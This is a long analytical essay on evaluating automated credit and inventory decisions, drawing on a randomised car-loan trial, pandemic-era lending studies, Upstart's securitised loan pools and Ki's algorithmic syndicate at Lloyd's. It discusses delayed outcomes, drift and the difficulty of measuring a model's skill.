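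Suppose that, across the whole portfolio, the machine prevents 8.3% of defaults at every loan age, as it did at 36 months. A lender would then need about 8,600 loans decided by the machine and as many decided by humans to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at 36 months with a conventional test. At 12 months it would need about 64,000 of each, because so few loans have defaulted by then. This trial had about 46,000 of each. Its 12-month estimate was almost exactly zero, so the machine's advantage may have been smaller among early defaults, but a lender of ordinary size would have too few loans to tell.

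### Judging loans with years left to run

The average loan in the trial had a term of 69 months, so it had to begin by October 2013 to reach the end of its term by July 2019. Only 18,899 of the 141,023 loans had terms that ended in time. Jansen and colleagues reported these separately from the loans with later end dates:

| | Terms over by July 2019 | Terms still running |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | about 18,900 | about 120,000 |
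| Profit on underwriters' loans | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Machine's difference in profit (points) | +2.5 (0.6) | +2.7 (0.3) |
| Underwriters' loans in default | 32.3% | 22.2% |
| Machine's difference in defaults (points) | −1.7 (0.7) | −1.6 (0.4) |

*Standard errors in brackets.*

The results for the two groups are very similar. On the finished loans alone, the machine's profit was 9.5% higher, an estimate more than four standard errors from zero. The evidence on defaults is weaker. The data on finished loans are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 0.3 to 3.1 points, so the 6.8% figure, though it looks precise, depends substantially on loans that hadn't finished.

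The profit figures in the two columns also have different sources. Those in the first column come from cash the lender received, but for running loans, Jansen and colleagues had to forecast the remaining payments. They trained several machine-learning models on more than 15 years of loans made before the trial, predicted each borrower's chance of default, and spread that risk over the loan's life according to when earlier borrowers had defaulted. This is a more elaborate version of extending a vintage curve. The combined model had an AUC of 0.71, so its ranking of borrowers was useful but far from perfect.

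These forecasts were trained only on loans that human underwriters had approved. Suppose two borrowers have identical files and loan terms, but an underwriter approved one after hearing something reassuring from the dealer, and the machine approved the other. The forecast gives both the same risk, so if the underwriter's information was good, the forecast does not capture its value. The second column is therefore only partly independent support for the first, and the 2.5 points on finished loans are the safer estimate, even though they come from fewer loans.

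Counting all defaults to date would have led the lender to overstate the machine's advantage. By July 2019, 24.5% of the underwriters' loans had defaulted, compared with 21.3% of the machine's, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. When Jansen and colleagues compared only loans made in the same month, the gap halved to 1.6 points. This is probably because the company sent more of its business to the machine towards the end of the period, as managers became more confident in it. The machine's loans were therefore younger on average and had had less time to default.

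The other mistake is to look only at loans that have already ended. Many of the roughly 82,500 such loans ended early because the borrower defaulted or paid them off. The underwriters' profit on this group was 17.6%, a third lower than on loans that had reached the end of their terms. That made the level of profit badly misleading, although the machine's lead happened to be about the same, at 2.8 points.

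### The applications that led to no loan

Only about 7% of the applications became loans. The lender refused the others or lost the bid, so the data contain no results for them. Random assignment partly solves this problem because it gave the two systems similar applicants. The lender can compare the total profit each system made from its share of the applications without knowing how refused applicants would have behaved. That comparison is enough to choose between the systems, but it doesn't show whether either was right to refuse a particular person.

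The published comparison uses profit per loan, which a system can raise by accepting only the best applicants. The machine doesn't seem to have done this. It made 70,990 loans and the underwriters made 69,945, with almost identical average sizes. But the company changed how it split applications between them near the end of the trial, so the similar totals don't prove that the two sides accepted applicants equally often.

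The underwriters and the machine chose different borrowers. Among the underwriters' borrowers, 53% had a past bankruptcy, compared with 34% of the machine's. The machine's borrowers had slightly lower credit scores and incomes. Indarte wanted to see the same characteristics for refused applicants, which would show whether the two groups started out alike, and to know more about how the company did the random assignment.

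The underwriters may also have behaved differently because they were working alongside a possible replacement. The staff almost certainly knew about the experiment, although borrowers and dealers did not. Automated scores can change how hard people work, and *The Incentive Effect of Scores* studied this in a randomised trial with credit committees.

### Letting people adjust a machine's credit limit

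Many lenders that buy an automated system keep their staff and let them adjust its output. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this with 428 suppliers that let their business customers pay after delivery. All used a platform called Credit2B, where a neural network predicted whether each customer would pay late, then turned the prediction into a score and a recommended credit limit. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, too many to review by hand.

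On 30 November 2018, the platform gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for moving the recommended limit up or down, and told them to use it to add their "expertise and private information". The other half still saw only the model's figure. Neither group knew it was part of an experiment.

The trial compared more human discretion with less. Before suppliers had the slider, the amounts they lent already differed from the recommendations by 62% on average, although a quarter of the loans matched almost exactly. Credit2B didn't save the slider's movements, so Costello and colleagues inferred its use from how much customers owed. The gap between lending and recommendation grew by 18% more in the slider group than in the other group. Suppliers made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and total lending did not change detectably.

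The fall in late payment was 13% larger for suppliers with the slider. The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones on social media, probably because the neural network already had enough information about them.

When several suppliers were competing for a customer, discretion made payment worse. Orders at suppliers with the slider grew by 68% more than at the others, so these suppliers may have knowingly accepted some late payment in return for sales. However, Costello and colleagues could not link the extra orders to particular customers, and some of the order data were customers' own projections.

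The follow-up covered only January and February 2019. This is less of a problem than it would be for mortgages, because trade credit usually falls due within weeks. But "late" meant that a payment had moved from on time to as much as 30 days overdue, which is a proxy for never being paid. A higher credit limit could itself help a struggling customer keep up for two months. Costello and colleagues also found that fewer debts went to collection agencies and that customers' scores from another credit bureau rose by two to three points on a 100-point scale. The collections result is more convincing, because a credit score is itself a forecast. The researchers caution that the experiment can't measure the long-run effect of discretion.

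Costello and coauthors based their customer groups on earlier theory but did not register them in advance, which makes the differences between groups less certain than the overall result. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board, as the paper discloses.

People did worst with difficult car buyers in one lending trial but were most useful with obscure companies in the other, because the two groups were hard to judge for different reasons. The car buyers had full credit files with many warning signs, and a formula weighs those well. The obscure companies had left few records for a model to use, but their suppliers knew them from dealing with them month after month. An underwriter who sees a car buyer's application once, while competing for a commission, has no comparable knowledge to add.

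### Trials in stock ordering

Retailers have run similar trials with stock orders. *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning* tested a new ordering model at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. Companies usually forecast demand and the supplier's lead time, then calculate an order from those forecasts. The JD.com model is a neural network that calculates the order quantity directly from the data.

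The network was trained on past orders. Once an order has arrived and the goods have sold, a computer can calculate what the best order would have been. If the shop had 30 units left and customers wanted 120 before the next delivery could arrive, the ideal order was 90. The network is given only what the company knew on the day of the order and learns to get as close as possible to that ideal figure. This training depends on late results, but the best answer for each order becomes known within weeks or months, so a large retailer can collect millions of examples.

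In the field experiment, the model reduced both the cost of holding stock and the cost of running out, compared with the company's existing method. It matters that both fell, because a system that simply orders less will cut holding costs at once and cause shortages only later. Suppose goods take four weeks to arrive and a shop has six weeks' stock on its shelves or on the way. If a new system stops ordering altogether, the shop saves money for six weeks before it runs out of anything, so the system would look successful in a four-week trial. In the early weeks of any such trial, much of what customers buy was also ordered by the old system.

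The JD.com trial used the company's existing ordering method as its benchmark, so a retailer with a better method might save less. The costs of running out of stock are also partly guesswork, as they are in any shop.

Other experiments examine what happens when staff can overrule the system. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* measured the effect on profit at a car parts retailer. Most firms allow overrides because a manager may know something that isn't in the data. For example, a merchant might double an order for brake pads after hearing that a local taxi firm had bought 200 cars of the same model.

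Ordinary company records are a poor guide to whether overriding an automated order is profitable. Merchants override the orders that look wrong to them, so the overridden products already differ from the rest, and the records don't show what the tool's order would have earned. An experiment can avoid these problems by randomly allowing or preventing overrides.

Spare parts also make the delay unusually long for a shop, because a part for an old model may sell only twice a year. If a merchant orders ten when the tool recommended two, the extra eight might take four years to sell, and the accounts could list them as valuable stock until then. A trial of a few months would show whether the shop ran out of fast-selling parts, but not the full cost of overstocking slow ones.

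Price changes are easier to judge because sales usually respond within days, although a deep discount in March can use up stock that would have sold at full price in April. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, to measure how managers' interventions in its pricing algorithm affected commercial performance.

### Using a trial's results elsewhere

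Random assignment made the car lender's comparison fair, but only for the economic conditions during the trial. The trial began well after the 2008 financial crisis, and its data ended before the pandemic. Evidence on car loans from the pandemic suggests the opposite result.

The result may not hold for other lenders. Indarte suggests that algorithms may do less well with small-business loans, where information outside the file matters more. Charging a little more interest may also cause fewer extra defaults on car loans than on other debts, because someone who needs a car to get to work will try hard to keep up the payments. The machine's profit also depended on winning as many loans as the underwriters while charging higher rates, which may become harder if competing lenders adopt similar equations.

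None of these trials tested a language-model agent. The car lender used a regression formula, and Credit2B and JD.com used neural networks built for one task. If a lender began testing an agent in October 2026 with the same 69-month loans, the first of them would reach full term in July 2032. By then, the lender would probably have replaced the underlying model several times. It could expect useful evidence on defaults sooner, perhaps after two years, but only about the version that made those loans.

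One way to avoid the first problem is to keep a small part of the trial running indefinitely. The car lender made about 2,100 loans a month. If it had moved all but a random 5% to the machine, its underwriters would still have made about 105 loans a month. At $480 in lost profit per loan, this would have cost about $50,000 a month. A year of these loans would be enough to detect a difference of just over three percentage points between human and machine default rates, if the default rate were around 20%. The lender would still have to wait for the loans to age, but when a recession came, it would already have human and machine loans from the same months to compare.

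## How deployed lenders fared when conditions changed

When the pandemic reached the United States in March 2020, car lenders had no repayment records from anything like it. Their automated systems had learned from years of ordinary lending, and a loan made that month would not have a 12-month result until March 2021. Some lenders also had people decide some of their applications, so researchers could later compare human and automated decisions.

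Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied about 4.5 million US loans for new cars, made in roughly the two years on either side of the pandemic's start. Car lenders often bundle their loans and sell investors bonds backed by the repayments. US rules require monthly records of every loan behind a publicly sold bond, and those records show whether each loan was underwritten automatically or by a person. About 84% were marked as automated. The records don't identify the software, so "automated" could mean a scoring model, a set of fixed rules or a combination.

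Lenders varied widely in how much of their underwriting they automated. Ford Credit and Capital One automated almost all of it, while people still underwrote more than half the loans at Nissan's finance company and all of them at Fifth Third Bank.

### Borrowers on either side of a cut-off

Comparing all automated loans with all manual ones would be unfair, because the system typically approves applicants with clean records, rejects the riskiest and passes the rest to a credit analyst. Khoei therefore looked for credit scores at which a lender's use of automation rose sharply. She found one at Nissan's finance company, at 720, and two at Volkswagen's, at 660 and 700. The chance of an automated decision jumped by 16 to 24 percentage points at these cut-offs.

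A borrower with a score of 719 is much like one with 721, so if their loans turn out differently, the extra automation is a likely cause. She took about 180,000 loans within 20 points of a cut-off and, in essence, calculated

effect of automation = jump in default rate at the cut-off / jump in automated share at the cut-off

For example, if defaults rise by 0.2 points where the automated share rises by 10 points, the estimated effect of automating a loan is 2 points. She then estimated how much this effect changed for loans made after the pandemic began. The figures below are in percentage points, and the ranges are calculated from her published test statistics.

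| Loan age | Automated minus manual defaults, earlier loans | Change for later loans | 95% range for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | +1.3 | +3.6 | −0.7 to +7.9 |
| 24 months | +0.5 | +9.1 | +1.4 to +16.8 |
| 36 months | +1.6 | +14.3 | +2.5 to +26.1 |

She concludes that the two methods performed alike in stable times and that automation did much worse afterwards. The evidence that they performed alike is weak. The 95% range for the earlier 36-month difference runs from about −11 to +15 points, easily wide enough to include an advantage like the one in the randomised car-loan trial, where the machine's loans defaulted 1.7 points less often at that age. The study also groups loans by when lenders approved them, so many of the "stable" loans went through the pandemic too. A loan made in June 2019, for example, was nine months old when the pandemic began, and its 36-month window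 closed in June 2022.

The later estimates are statistically significant at 24 and 36 months, but they are too large to take literally. Her published averages imply that the 24-month default rate near the cut-offs fell from about 2.1% on the earlier loans to about 0.6% on the later ones, so automated loans can only have done worse by improving less than manual ones. Crossing a cut-off also changed whether the decision was automated for only about six in 100 later borrowers. If automation had raised those borrowers' default rate by nine or ten percentage points, they would account for most of the defaults just above the cut-offs, which is hard to believe. There may well be a real difference, but it is probably closer to one or two points than to nine.

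### Tighter terms or better judgement

Khoei argues that human underwriters, unlike the systems, could anticipate layoffs in the industries the pandemic hit hardest. They could also discount credit scores, which had risen because government aid and paused debt payments made borrowers look financially healthier than they were. A scoring model fitted to earlier loans would assign a score of 700 the same risk as before.

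The records contain no notes of what any underwriter was thinking, so she infers it from the loan terms. After the pandemic began, automated loans became larger than manual ones relative to the value of the car, and their interest rates rose by more. She takes this to mean that people tightened their terms while the systems kept operating as before. But the estimates measure only the difference between the two groups, so they would look the same if people had changed nothing and the systems had become more generous. The estimates are also implausibly large. The average loan near the cut-offs was about 102% of the car's value, and the estimated shift was 57 percentage points.

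The finding also depends on the period studied. The July draft of *When Models Fail* (2025) covered loans made up to September 2020, to study lenders before they had time to adjust. The estimated change in 36-month defaults was already 6.3 points, but the size of loans, their interest rates and their ratio to the car's value did not change significantly. The draft takes this as evidence that automated systems were rigid, while the September version found that terms did change and credits human flexibility. Because the same explanation is used for opposite results, it needs more direct evidence, such as underwriters' notes.

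A lender needs people if they chose better borrowers, but if they simply lent less against each car, the lender could get much of the benefit by lowering the maximum loan in its automated rules. It could make that change in a day, without repayment data. Higher interest rates may also have caused some of the extra defaults on automated loans by making the payments harder to afford, as Khoei acknowledges.

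Her cut-offs cover only borrowers with fairly good credit. To include riskier ones, she compared fully automated lenders with those that used both methods. The data include 23 lenders, according to a conference poster on the same work, Khoei (2026), *When Models Fail*. After the pandemic began, defaults at the fully automated lenders rose relative to the others by 1.2 points at 12 months, 1.9 at 24 months and 2.6 at 36 months. The increase was largest among borrowers with low credit scores.

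Government relief could produce a similar pattern without any model failing. Before the pandemic, 2.2% of the fully automated lenders' loans defaulted within 36 months, compared with 8.3% at the mixed lenders, which served riskier customers. If relief halved defaults everywhere, the rate would fall by 1.1 percentage points at the automated lenders and by about 4.2 at the mixed ones. The automated lenders would appear to have deteriorated by about 3 points relative to the others, slightly more than the 2.6 that Khoei estimated. Defaults across her whole sample did fall by roughly half or more.

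She compared borrowers with similar credit scores and incomes in the same period, which removes some of this effect. The comparison removes all of it only if such similar borrowers would have defaulted equally often at both kinds of lender. Comparing percentage falls in default rates, as well as percentage-point falls, would be a useful check.

The gap near the cut-offs narrowed again in data extending to three years after the pandemic began. Khoei suggests that lenders had retrained their models on newer results by then. The timing fits, but relief also ended and the economy recovered over the same period, and the records don't include the dates when lenders updated their models.

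### How much work people could take over

If human judgement is more valuable in a crisis, a lender would want to send more applications to people when one begins. Khoei reports that lenders moved only 2.6% of their loans from automated to human review. She attributes the small shift to a shortage of underwriters. Existing staff were already busy, and new ones take a long time to hire and train. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters.

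It is doubtful that lenders shifted towards human review. Any such shift was small, and they may have moved the other way. Her estimate compares fully automated lenders with mixed ones, and if the published table is labelled correctly, its negative sign means that mixed lenders became more automated relative to the rest. Going by her averages, the automated share near the cut-offs rose from about 28% to 41%, though she describes the overall share as stable from 2018 to 2022.

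The shortage is plausible, but Khoei has no figures on workloads or hiring at these lenders and instead cites research on mortgage lenders that struggled to expand their staff during the pandemic. The limit could be tight for the large lender in the earlier examples, which makes 10,000 loans a month from about 16,700 applications. If it refers a quarter of the applications to people, and each reviewer handles 20 a day, it needs ten reviewers. Referring another 2.6% of applications would take one more reviewer, but reviewing all of them would take 30 more. The lender would need those 30 within weeks, and they would have to be able to judge conditions that nobody had seen before.

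A lender in this position would do better to choose which cases its ten reviewers see. In spring 2020, for example, it could have sent them applications from hotel and airline workers instead of those with mismatched paperwork. But this works only if the lender still has people who underwrite regularly.

### Online lenders that stopped

Small-business lenders on one US online platform reacted very differently to the same shock. In *Models behaving badly*, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) studied daily applications and offers from March 2020. These lenders fed data such as credit scores and bank statements into statistical models and, unlike many banks, had no long relationship with the borrower. Applications more than doubled at their peak, and the applicants' measured credit quality improved, but by the end of the month the number of offers had fallen to less than a tenth of its highest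 level.

As conditions worsened, the lenders kept making loans on much the same terms, with little adjustment for how badly the pandemic had hit an applicant's business, and then stopped lending. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the lenders relied on their models until they realised the models no longer suited the conditions.

An earlier version of the paper, the November 2022 revision of Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2021), *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?*, gives a different main explanation, which is that the lenders ran out of money. Online lenders have no deposits, so they borrow to fund their loans or sell the loans to investors. They can lose both sources of funding when existing loans lose value. After allowing for differences between applicants, the chance of an offer fell from 48.2% to 14.4% during March 2020. The lenders answered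 applications as quickly as before, so an overload of paperwork can't explain the fall.

The best evidence comes from applications that went to several lenders at once. Cautious lenders kept making offers to businesses that less cautious ones turned down, the reverse of what one would normally expect. The lenders with the riskiest existing loans also tended to stop lending first. Both patterns fit a shortage of money, because risky loans go bad first and use up a lender's funds. They could also fit a loss of trust in the models, if models of risky borrowers become unreliable sooner. Both probably contributed, since investors who doubt a lender's models have good reason to stop funding it. The study can't show that lenders stopped because their own checks had found a fault.

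For a lender that does have the money, whether it should stop or continue depends on a default rate it won't know for months. The large lender normally makes $200 a loan and loses $6,000 on each default, so every extra percentage point of defaults costs it $60 a loan. It stays profitable until the rate rises by 3.3 points. Stopping for a year earns nothing. Continuing for a year earns $16.8 million if the default rate rises by one point and loses $48 million if it rises by ten.

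A lender that stops lending in a crisis also collects no results from it, so a year later its newest records still date from before the crisis. If it instead made a random tenth of the loans it would normally make, it would limit the loss in the bad case to $4.8 million and still add 1,000 loans a month to its records. Stopping entirely also hurts borrowers, and many small firms that use online lenders have trouble getting credit elsewhere.

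### Italian banks in the first year of the pandemic

Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025), in the Bank for International Settlements working paper *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, asked whether banks that used AI to assess borrowers treated long-standing business customers differently. They combined a survey of Italian banks with loan records for 2019 and 2020. Nine of the 124 banks used AI on large datasets to help evaluate creditworthiness at the start, and 14 of the remaining 117 did by the end. The survey doesn't describe the models or how much of each decision was left to staff, so this is evidence about banks that used AI, not about decisions made by AI alone.

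The study covered about 170,000 firms that each borrowed from at least two banks. This let Gambacorta and colleagues compare how different banks treated the same firm in the same quarter, so differences in firms' need for money don't distort the result. They estimated how the length of a firm's relationship with a bank affected the growth of its loans and the interest it paid. The figures below are for ordinary term loans and show, in percentage points, the effect of a relationship about 2.7 times as long.

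| | Banks using AI | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly loan growth, 2019 | +0.75 | −0.45 |
| Quarterly loan growth, 2020 | +0.65 | +0.91 |
| Interest rate, 2019 | +0.09 | +0.16 |
| Interest rate, 2020 | +0.05 | +0.07 |

At banks without AI, long-standing customers got less new credit than others in 2019, then got more when the pandemic came, and the extra interest they paid shrank. At banks with AI, the effect of a long relationship hardly changed. In 2020, the two groups of banks treated long-standing customers roughly the same, with differences small enough to be due to chance. Long-standing customers of AI-using banks didn't get the additional help that other banks gave, but they had been treated better before the crisis.

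At the online lenders, by contrast, credit disappeared. The Italian banks had deposits, and the government guaranteed many of the term loans they made in 2020, so a bad prediction would have cost them less. Gambacorta and colleagues measured the amount and price of credit but not defaults, so their results can't show whether the AI-using banks judged borrowers well. A bank that declined to lend more to an old customer in 2020 may have failed to recognise a sound business in temporary trouble, or it may have correctly predicted that the business would close.

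### Why the trial and the pandemic studies can both be right

Jansen and colleagues found in a trial that a machine chose better car loans than people did. Khoei found the opposite for a later period, when the borrowers were different and people were doing a different job.

| Study | Borrowers | Period | System | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | US car buyers, mostly with poor credit | From about 2013, with results to July 2019 | Scoring formula | Higher profit and fewer defaults than underwriters |
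| Khoei, near cut-offs | New-car buyers at two lenders, scores around 640 to 740 | About two years either side of March 2020 | Unspecified automated underwriting | No detectable difference, then relatively more defaults |
| Ben-David and colleagues | Small US firms using one platform | March 2020 | Statistical models | Terms barely changed, then most lenders stopped |
| Gambacorta and colleagues | Italian firms with at least two banks | 2019 and 2020 | AI alongside other credit assessment | No extra support for long-standing customers |

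The trial and the cut-off comparison hardly conflict in their results for ordinary times. The cut-offs involve fairly safe borrowers, and the machine's advantage in the trial was smaller with such borrowers. The cut-off estimates are too imprecise to detect a small advantage.

The results for riskier borrowers are harder to reconcile. The machine had its biggest advantage with them in the trial, but fully automated lenders' results with them also deteriorated most in the pandemic. One explanation is drift, in which the warning signs a formula weighs stop predicting default as they did before. When people suddenly lose work, this happens first for those with no savings, who tend to be the borrowers with low scores. The formula's skill with complicated files would then be less useful in a crisis than in ordinary years.

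The people in the two studies also had different jobs. The trial's underwriters received a random share of all applications, while analysts at the lenders in the pandemic study mostly handled cases that a system had already set aside. The analysts may have been better than the machine at that narrower task, but that doesn't mean they would have done better across all applications.

Even if both results are right, a lender might do best to automate. Suppose the machine's loans default 1.7 points less often in ordinary years, as in the trial, and a crisis worsens its relative performance by 2.6 points, as in the comparison between lenders. The machine would produce fewer defaults overall unless crises took up more than about two years in three. With the 14.3-point estimate from the cut-offs, human underwriters would produce fewer defaults if crises took up more than about one year in eight.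 These figures come from different lenders, and the 14.3-point estimate is almost certainly too high, but they show that the case for keeping human underwriters depends heavily on how much a crisis worsens the machine's relative performance. A lender may also want protection against a bad year that could bankrupt it, even at some cost on average.

### What the pandemic can't settle about newer models

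Khoei studied millions of loans but only one pandemic, so her data can describe that recession precisely and still be a poor guide to the next one. The pandemic recession was unusual because many people lost their jobs while government support helped keep defaults down. In a recession without such support, a model that takes credit scores at face value would be affected less by inflated scores and perhaps more by job losses.

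The models have changed as well. ECB Banking Supervision, which oversees the largest banks in the euro area, found in data from 2023 and 2024 that banks using AI for credit scoring mainly used models built from decision trees. Banks told the supervisor that these models brought lower default rates, but those claims are self-reported and were made after the pandemic. Newer models may adapt faster if lenders feed them recent bank transactions, but they may also be more fragile if they depend on combinations of traits that stop predicting default when conditions change. None of the four studies can distinguish between these possibilities, and none examined an agent built on a language model.

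An agent could in principle do some of what Khoei credits people with doing, such as reading about layoffs at a local factory and asking someone who works there for a larger deposit. It could also overreact to the news and refuse creditworthy borrowers, and a lender wouldn't know how it handles a real shock until one happened.

A lender can test a scoring or machine-learning model against the pandemic instead of waiting for another crisis. It can refit the same type of model using only results known by February 2020, score the loans made that spring, and compare the predictions with what happened. This test leaves out everyone the lender refused. It would also overstate how well a language-model agent predicts, because the agent's training text almost certainly includes accounts of the pandemic.

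## Company records of automated underwriting and ordering

Researchers who studied lenders during the pandemic could see how the loans turned out, but not what anyone had predicted when the lenders made them. Company accounts and rating agencies' reports sometimes contain both the early forecast and the later result, as they do for Upstart, a US lending platform, and Ki, an insurer at Lloyd's of London. Press reports describe much of an older case at Nike, whose ordering software went wrong in 2000.

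### Upstart's loans from 2021 and 2022

Upstart has run an online platform for personal loans since 2014. Its machine-learning models assess applicants, and partner banks make the loans. Upstart says banks and credit unions usually keep the loans to lower-risk borrowers, while the riskier loans commonly go to institutional investors. Many of those loans go into pools that back notes, which are bonds repaid from the borrowers' payments.

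Investors bought one such pool, Upstart Securitization Trust 2022-1, in March 2022. Morningstar DBRS, a credit-rating agency, first expected it to lose 14.65% of its original balance over its life, after any recoveries from defaulters. By February 2024 it had already lost 21.11%, and borrowers still owed 38.25% of the original balance. The agency raised its forecast to 33.75%, which implied that the pool would lose about a third of what borrowers still owed. Three pools from 2021 were also losing more than the agency had first expected.

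These were the agency's forecasts, and Upstart's own predictions for the same loans may have been better or worse. But rating agencies base these forecasts largely on how a lender's earlier loans performed, so a miss this large suggests that the new loans performed differently from the earlier ones. Drift is a plausible reason, because anyone who based forecasts on the pandemic's low default rates would have expected too few defaults afterwards. The figures don't show whether the model was weak or the year was bad, because they don't compare Upstart's borrowers with similar people whom other lenders approved in the same months.

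Upstart's own published comparison looks much better. It sets the return that investors can expect from each quarterly vintage against the target set when the loans began. For loans from 2018 to the end of 2021, Upstart forecast that every vintage kept by its bank partners would meet or beat its target. For institutional buyers, it expected 12 vintages to beat the target and five to miss it. (That makes 17 vintages, although four years have only 16 quarters, so the two counts may cover slightly different periods.)

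This tally was partly a forecast, because the newest loans still had years to run. It also gave small and large vintages equal weight. If the 12 good vintages had been worth $100 million each and the five weak ones $500 million each, about two-thirds of the investors' money would have gone into loans that missed their target.

### What investors did before the final results

Buyers of the notes began to demand more protection long before anyone knew the final losses. This protection, called *credit enhancement*, absorbs losses before a note's holders lose anything. It comes partly from junior notes, whose holders take losses first. KBRA, another rating agency, published the initial credit enhancement for the safest notes in each pool and numbered the bond issues backed by loans from Upstart's platform.

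| Pool | Date | Number of the issue | Cushion for the safest notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-5 | November 2021 | 30th | 30.95% |
| 2022-1 | March 2022 | 35th | 33.50% |
| 2022-2 | May 2022 | 38th | 41.24% |
| 2023-2 | June 2023 | 42nd | 47.20% |

The cushion grew by ten percentage points in six months. KBRA counted eight new issues between November 2021 and May 2022, but KBRA (2023) counted only four more over the following 13 months. The comparison is rough because the pools had different structures, and rising interest rates would have made the notes harder to sell in 2022 even with a perfect model. Still, investors seem to have corrected their view of the loans well before February 2024, when Morningstar DBRS more than doubled its loss forecast for the 2022-1 pool.

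Holders of notes from three 2021 pools, which together had issued about $1.6 billion of notes, were eventually repaid in full. KBRA (2025) reported that the last notes of the 2021-2 pool had been repaid by November 2025, about four and a half years after their sale. KBRA (2026) reported full repayment for the 2021-4 pool in April 2026, and KBRA (2026) did so for the 2021-5 pool in May.

Morningstar DBRS had named two of these, 2021-4 and 2021-5, among the pools with higher losses than it first expected. The loans could do worse than forecast without noteholders losing money because the cushion and the borrowers' interest payments covered the difference. The extra losses fell on whoever owned the remaining stake in each pool, which is paid last. In 2026, the success of these investments could reasonably be judged differently depending on whether the measure was noteholders' returns or the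 original loss forecasts.

### Ranking borrowers and getting the level right

In its 2025 annual report, Upstart said that its business grows when its models get better at "separating and calibrating risk", which means ranking borrowers by risk and accurately predicting the overall level of defaults.

A model can rank borrowers correctly by risk and still misjudge how many will default. Suppose it predicts default rates of 5% and 10% for two groups of borrowers, who then default at 11% and 22%. The ranking is correct, but a lender that sets interest rates from those predictions will probably lose money. AUC, the measure that most of the lending studies use, depends only on the ranking, so it would not reveal this problem. The 2022-1 pool's losses are evidence of an error in the expected level of losses, but they don't show whether Upstart's model ranked the borrowers well.

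A lender can try to keep its model's predictions at the right level by feeding it current economic data, but the model may then overreact. Upstart told investors in late 2025 that a newer version, Model 22, had responded too strongly to signs of economic weakness and therefore approved fewer people. Repayment records alone can't confirm within a few months that a model has overreacted. Fewer defaults than predicted among approved borrowers would be consistent with a model that overestimates risk, but there are no repayment records for the people it rejected. The lender can see an unexpected fall in approvals immediately, but approvals would also fall if the risk were real and the model were right to approve fewer people.

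Upstart has also been expanding into products with little history. Its car and home lending each grew fivefold in 2025, according to the same annual report, so about five-sixths of the car and home loans it made in 2024 and 2025 were less than 12 months old at the end of 2025. In the last quarter, 11 outside partners funded 70% of these loans. The partners will learn from their returns whether the models suit these products, but not for some time.

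### How Ki follows other insurers

Lloyd's of London is a market where groups of investors, called syndicates, insure large or unusual risks. A single syndicate rarely wants to insure a whole oil platform or office tower, so a broker agrees the price and terms with one syndicate, the *lead*, and then persuades others to take shares of the policy on the same terms. Ki opened on 1 January 2021. Insurance Business' *Ki posts major profit jump in first year as standalone insurer* calls it the first digital "follow" syndicate at Lloyd's. Its system decides whether to take a share of a risk that another insurer has priced, and how large a share.

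Ki Syndicate 1618's *Report and Accounts 2021* describes how the syndicate uses an algorithm to underwrite insurance. A broker enters a policy on Ki's platform, and the algorithm rates how attractive it is, using factors such as whether the price looks high enough for the risk. The algorithm can then quote automatically, offering to take a larger share of more attractive policies. It follows only lead underwriters from an approved panel, within limits that managers have built into it. Staff review the whole portfolio daily, and Ki's actuaries examined the algorithm and judged it suitable for use. Ki developed it with University College London, but the report's description is too general to show whether it is, for example, a pricing formula or a machine-learning model. Other firms also write some of Ki's policies under delegated authority, so the syndicate's results don't depend only on the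 algorithm.

The contribution of Ki's algorithm is hard to see in a loss ratio. Suppose two policies each cost $1 million, and claims come to $400,000 on the first and $900,000 on the second. An insurer that took 5% of each would have a loss ratio of 65%. If the algorithm took 10% of the first and 2% of the second, Ki's loss ratio would be about 48%. The algorithm's choice of shares produces the 17-point improvement, while the 65% reflects the lead insurers' pricing and luck. Published accounts give only the equivalent of the 48%, so readers can't calculate the improvement from them.

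Ki could measure the difference better than a lender could, because when Ki declines a policy, other insurers usually cover it and learn what the claims cost. Brit, the insurance group that created Ki, remains an approved lead for every class of business that Ki writes. Brit's claims records should therefore include many policies that Ki's algorithm turned down or took only a small share of. Comparing those policies with the ones the algorithm favoured would solve much of the problem of selective labels.

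### Ki's first estimate of its claims

By the end of 2021, Ki had sold cover for $395.6 million in premiums but had earned only about half of that, because many policies still had months to run. It estimated that claims on the cover it had provided so far would total $124.1 million. It had paid $11.5 million of this. Another $81.8 million, about two-thirds of the estimate, was for claims that customers had not yet reported. Ki expected to pay almost half of the outstanding amount more than a year later, including $5.1 million more than five years later.

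A new insurer has no past claims from which to project new ones, so Ki's actuaries checked their estimates against Brit's established Syndicate 2987, which had written many of the same policies. The directors acknowledged that this might be the wrong benchmark. The benchmark also becomes less suitable the better Ki's algorithm chooses policies, because Ki's claims should then differ more from Brit's. The chain ladder becomes unreliable for much the same reason when an insurer's mix of customers changes.

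Ki's first-year accounts were a poor test of its algorithm. Its *combined ratio*, which is claims plus expenses as a share of premiums, was 109%. Anything above 100% is a loss before investment income. Two catastrophes, a winter storm in Texas and Hurricane Ida, accounted for 16 points of the ratio, and a new company's running costs are also high relative to the premiums it has earned. If Ki's estimate of its claims net of reinsurance had been 10% too high or too low, the true combined ratio would have been about 102% or 116%.

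### Why a year at Lloyd's stays open for three

Lloyd's normally keeps the accounts for a year's policies open for 36 months, mainly because one-year policies sold late in the year run through most of the next one. During the third year, more claims emerge and the insurer has time to assess them. At the end of that year, a later year of the same syndicate usually takes over the unpaid claims for a price, which is called *reinsurance to close*. Asta, which manages several syndicates, closed Syndicate 1985's 2023 year this way at the end of December 2025 (Asta, 2026).

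The price must still be based on an estimate of the remaining claims, so investors get a final result before anyone knows the final cost. If the estimate is too low, the investors in the later year bear the loss. For liability policies, this can happen long after the 36 months end.

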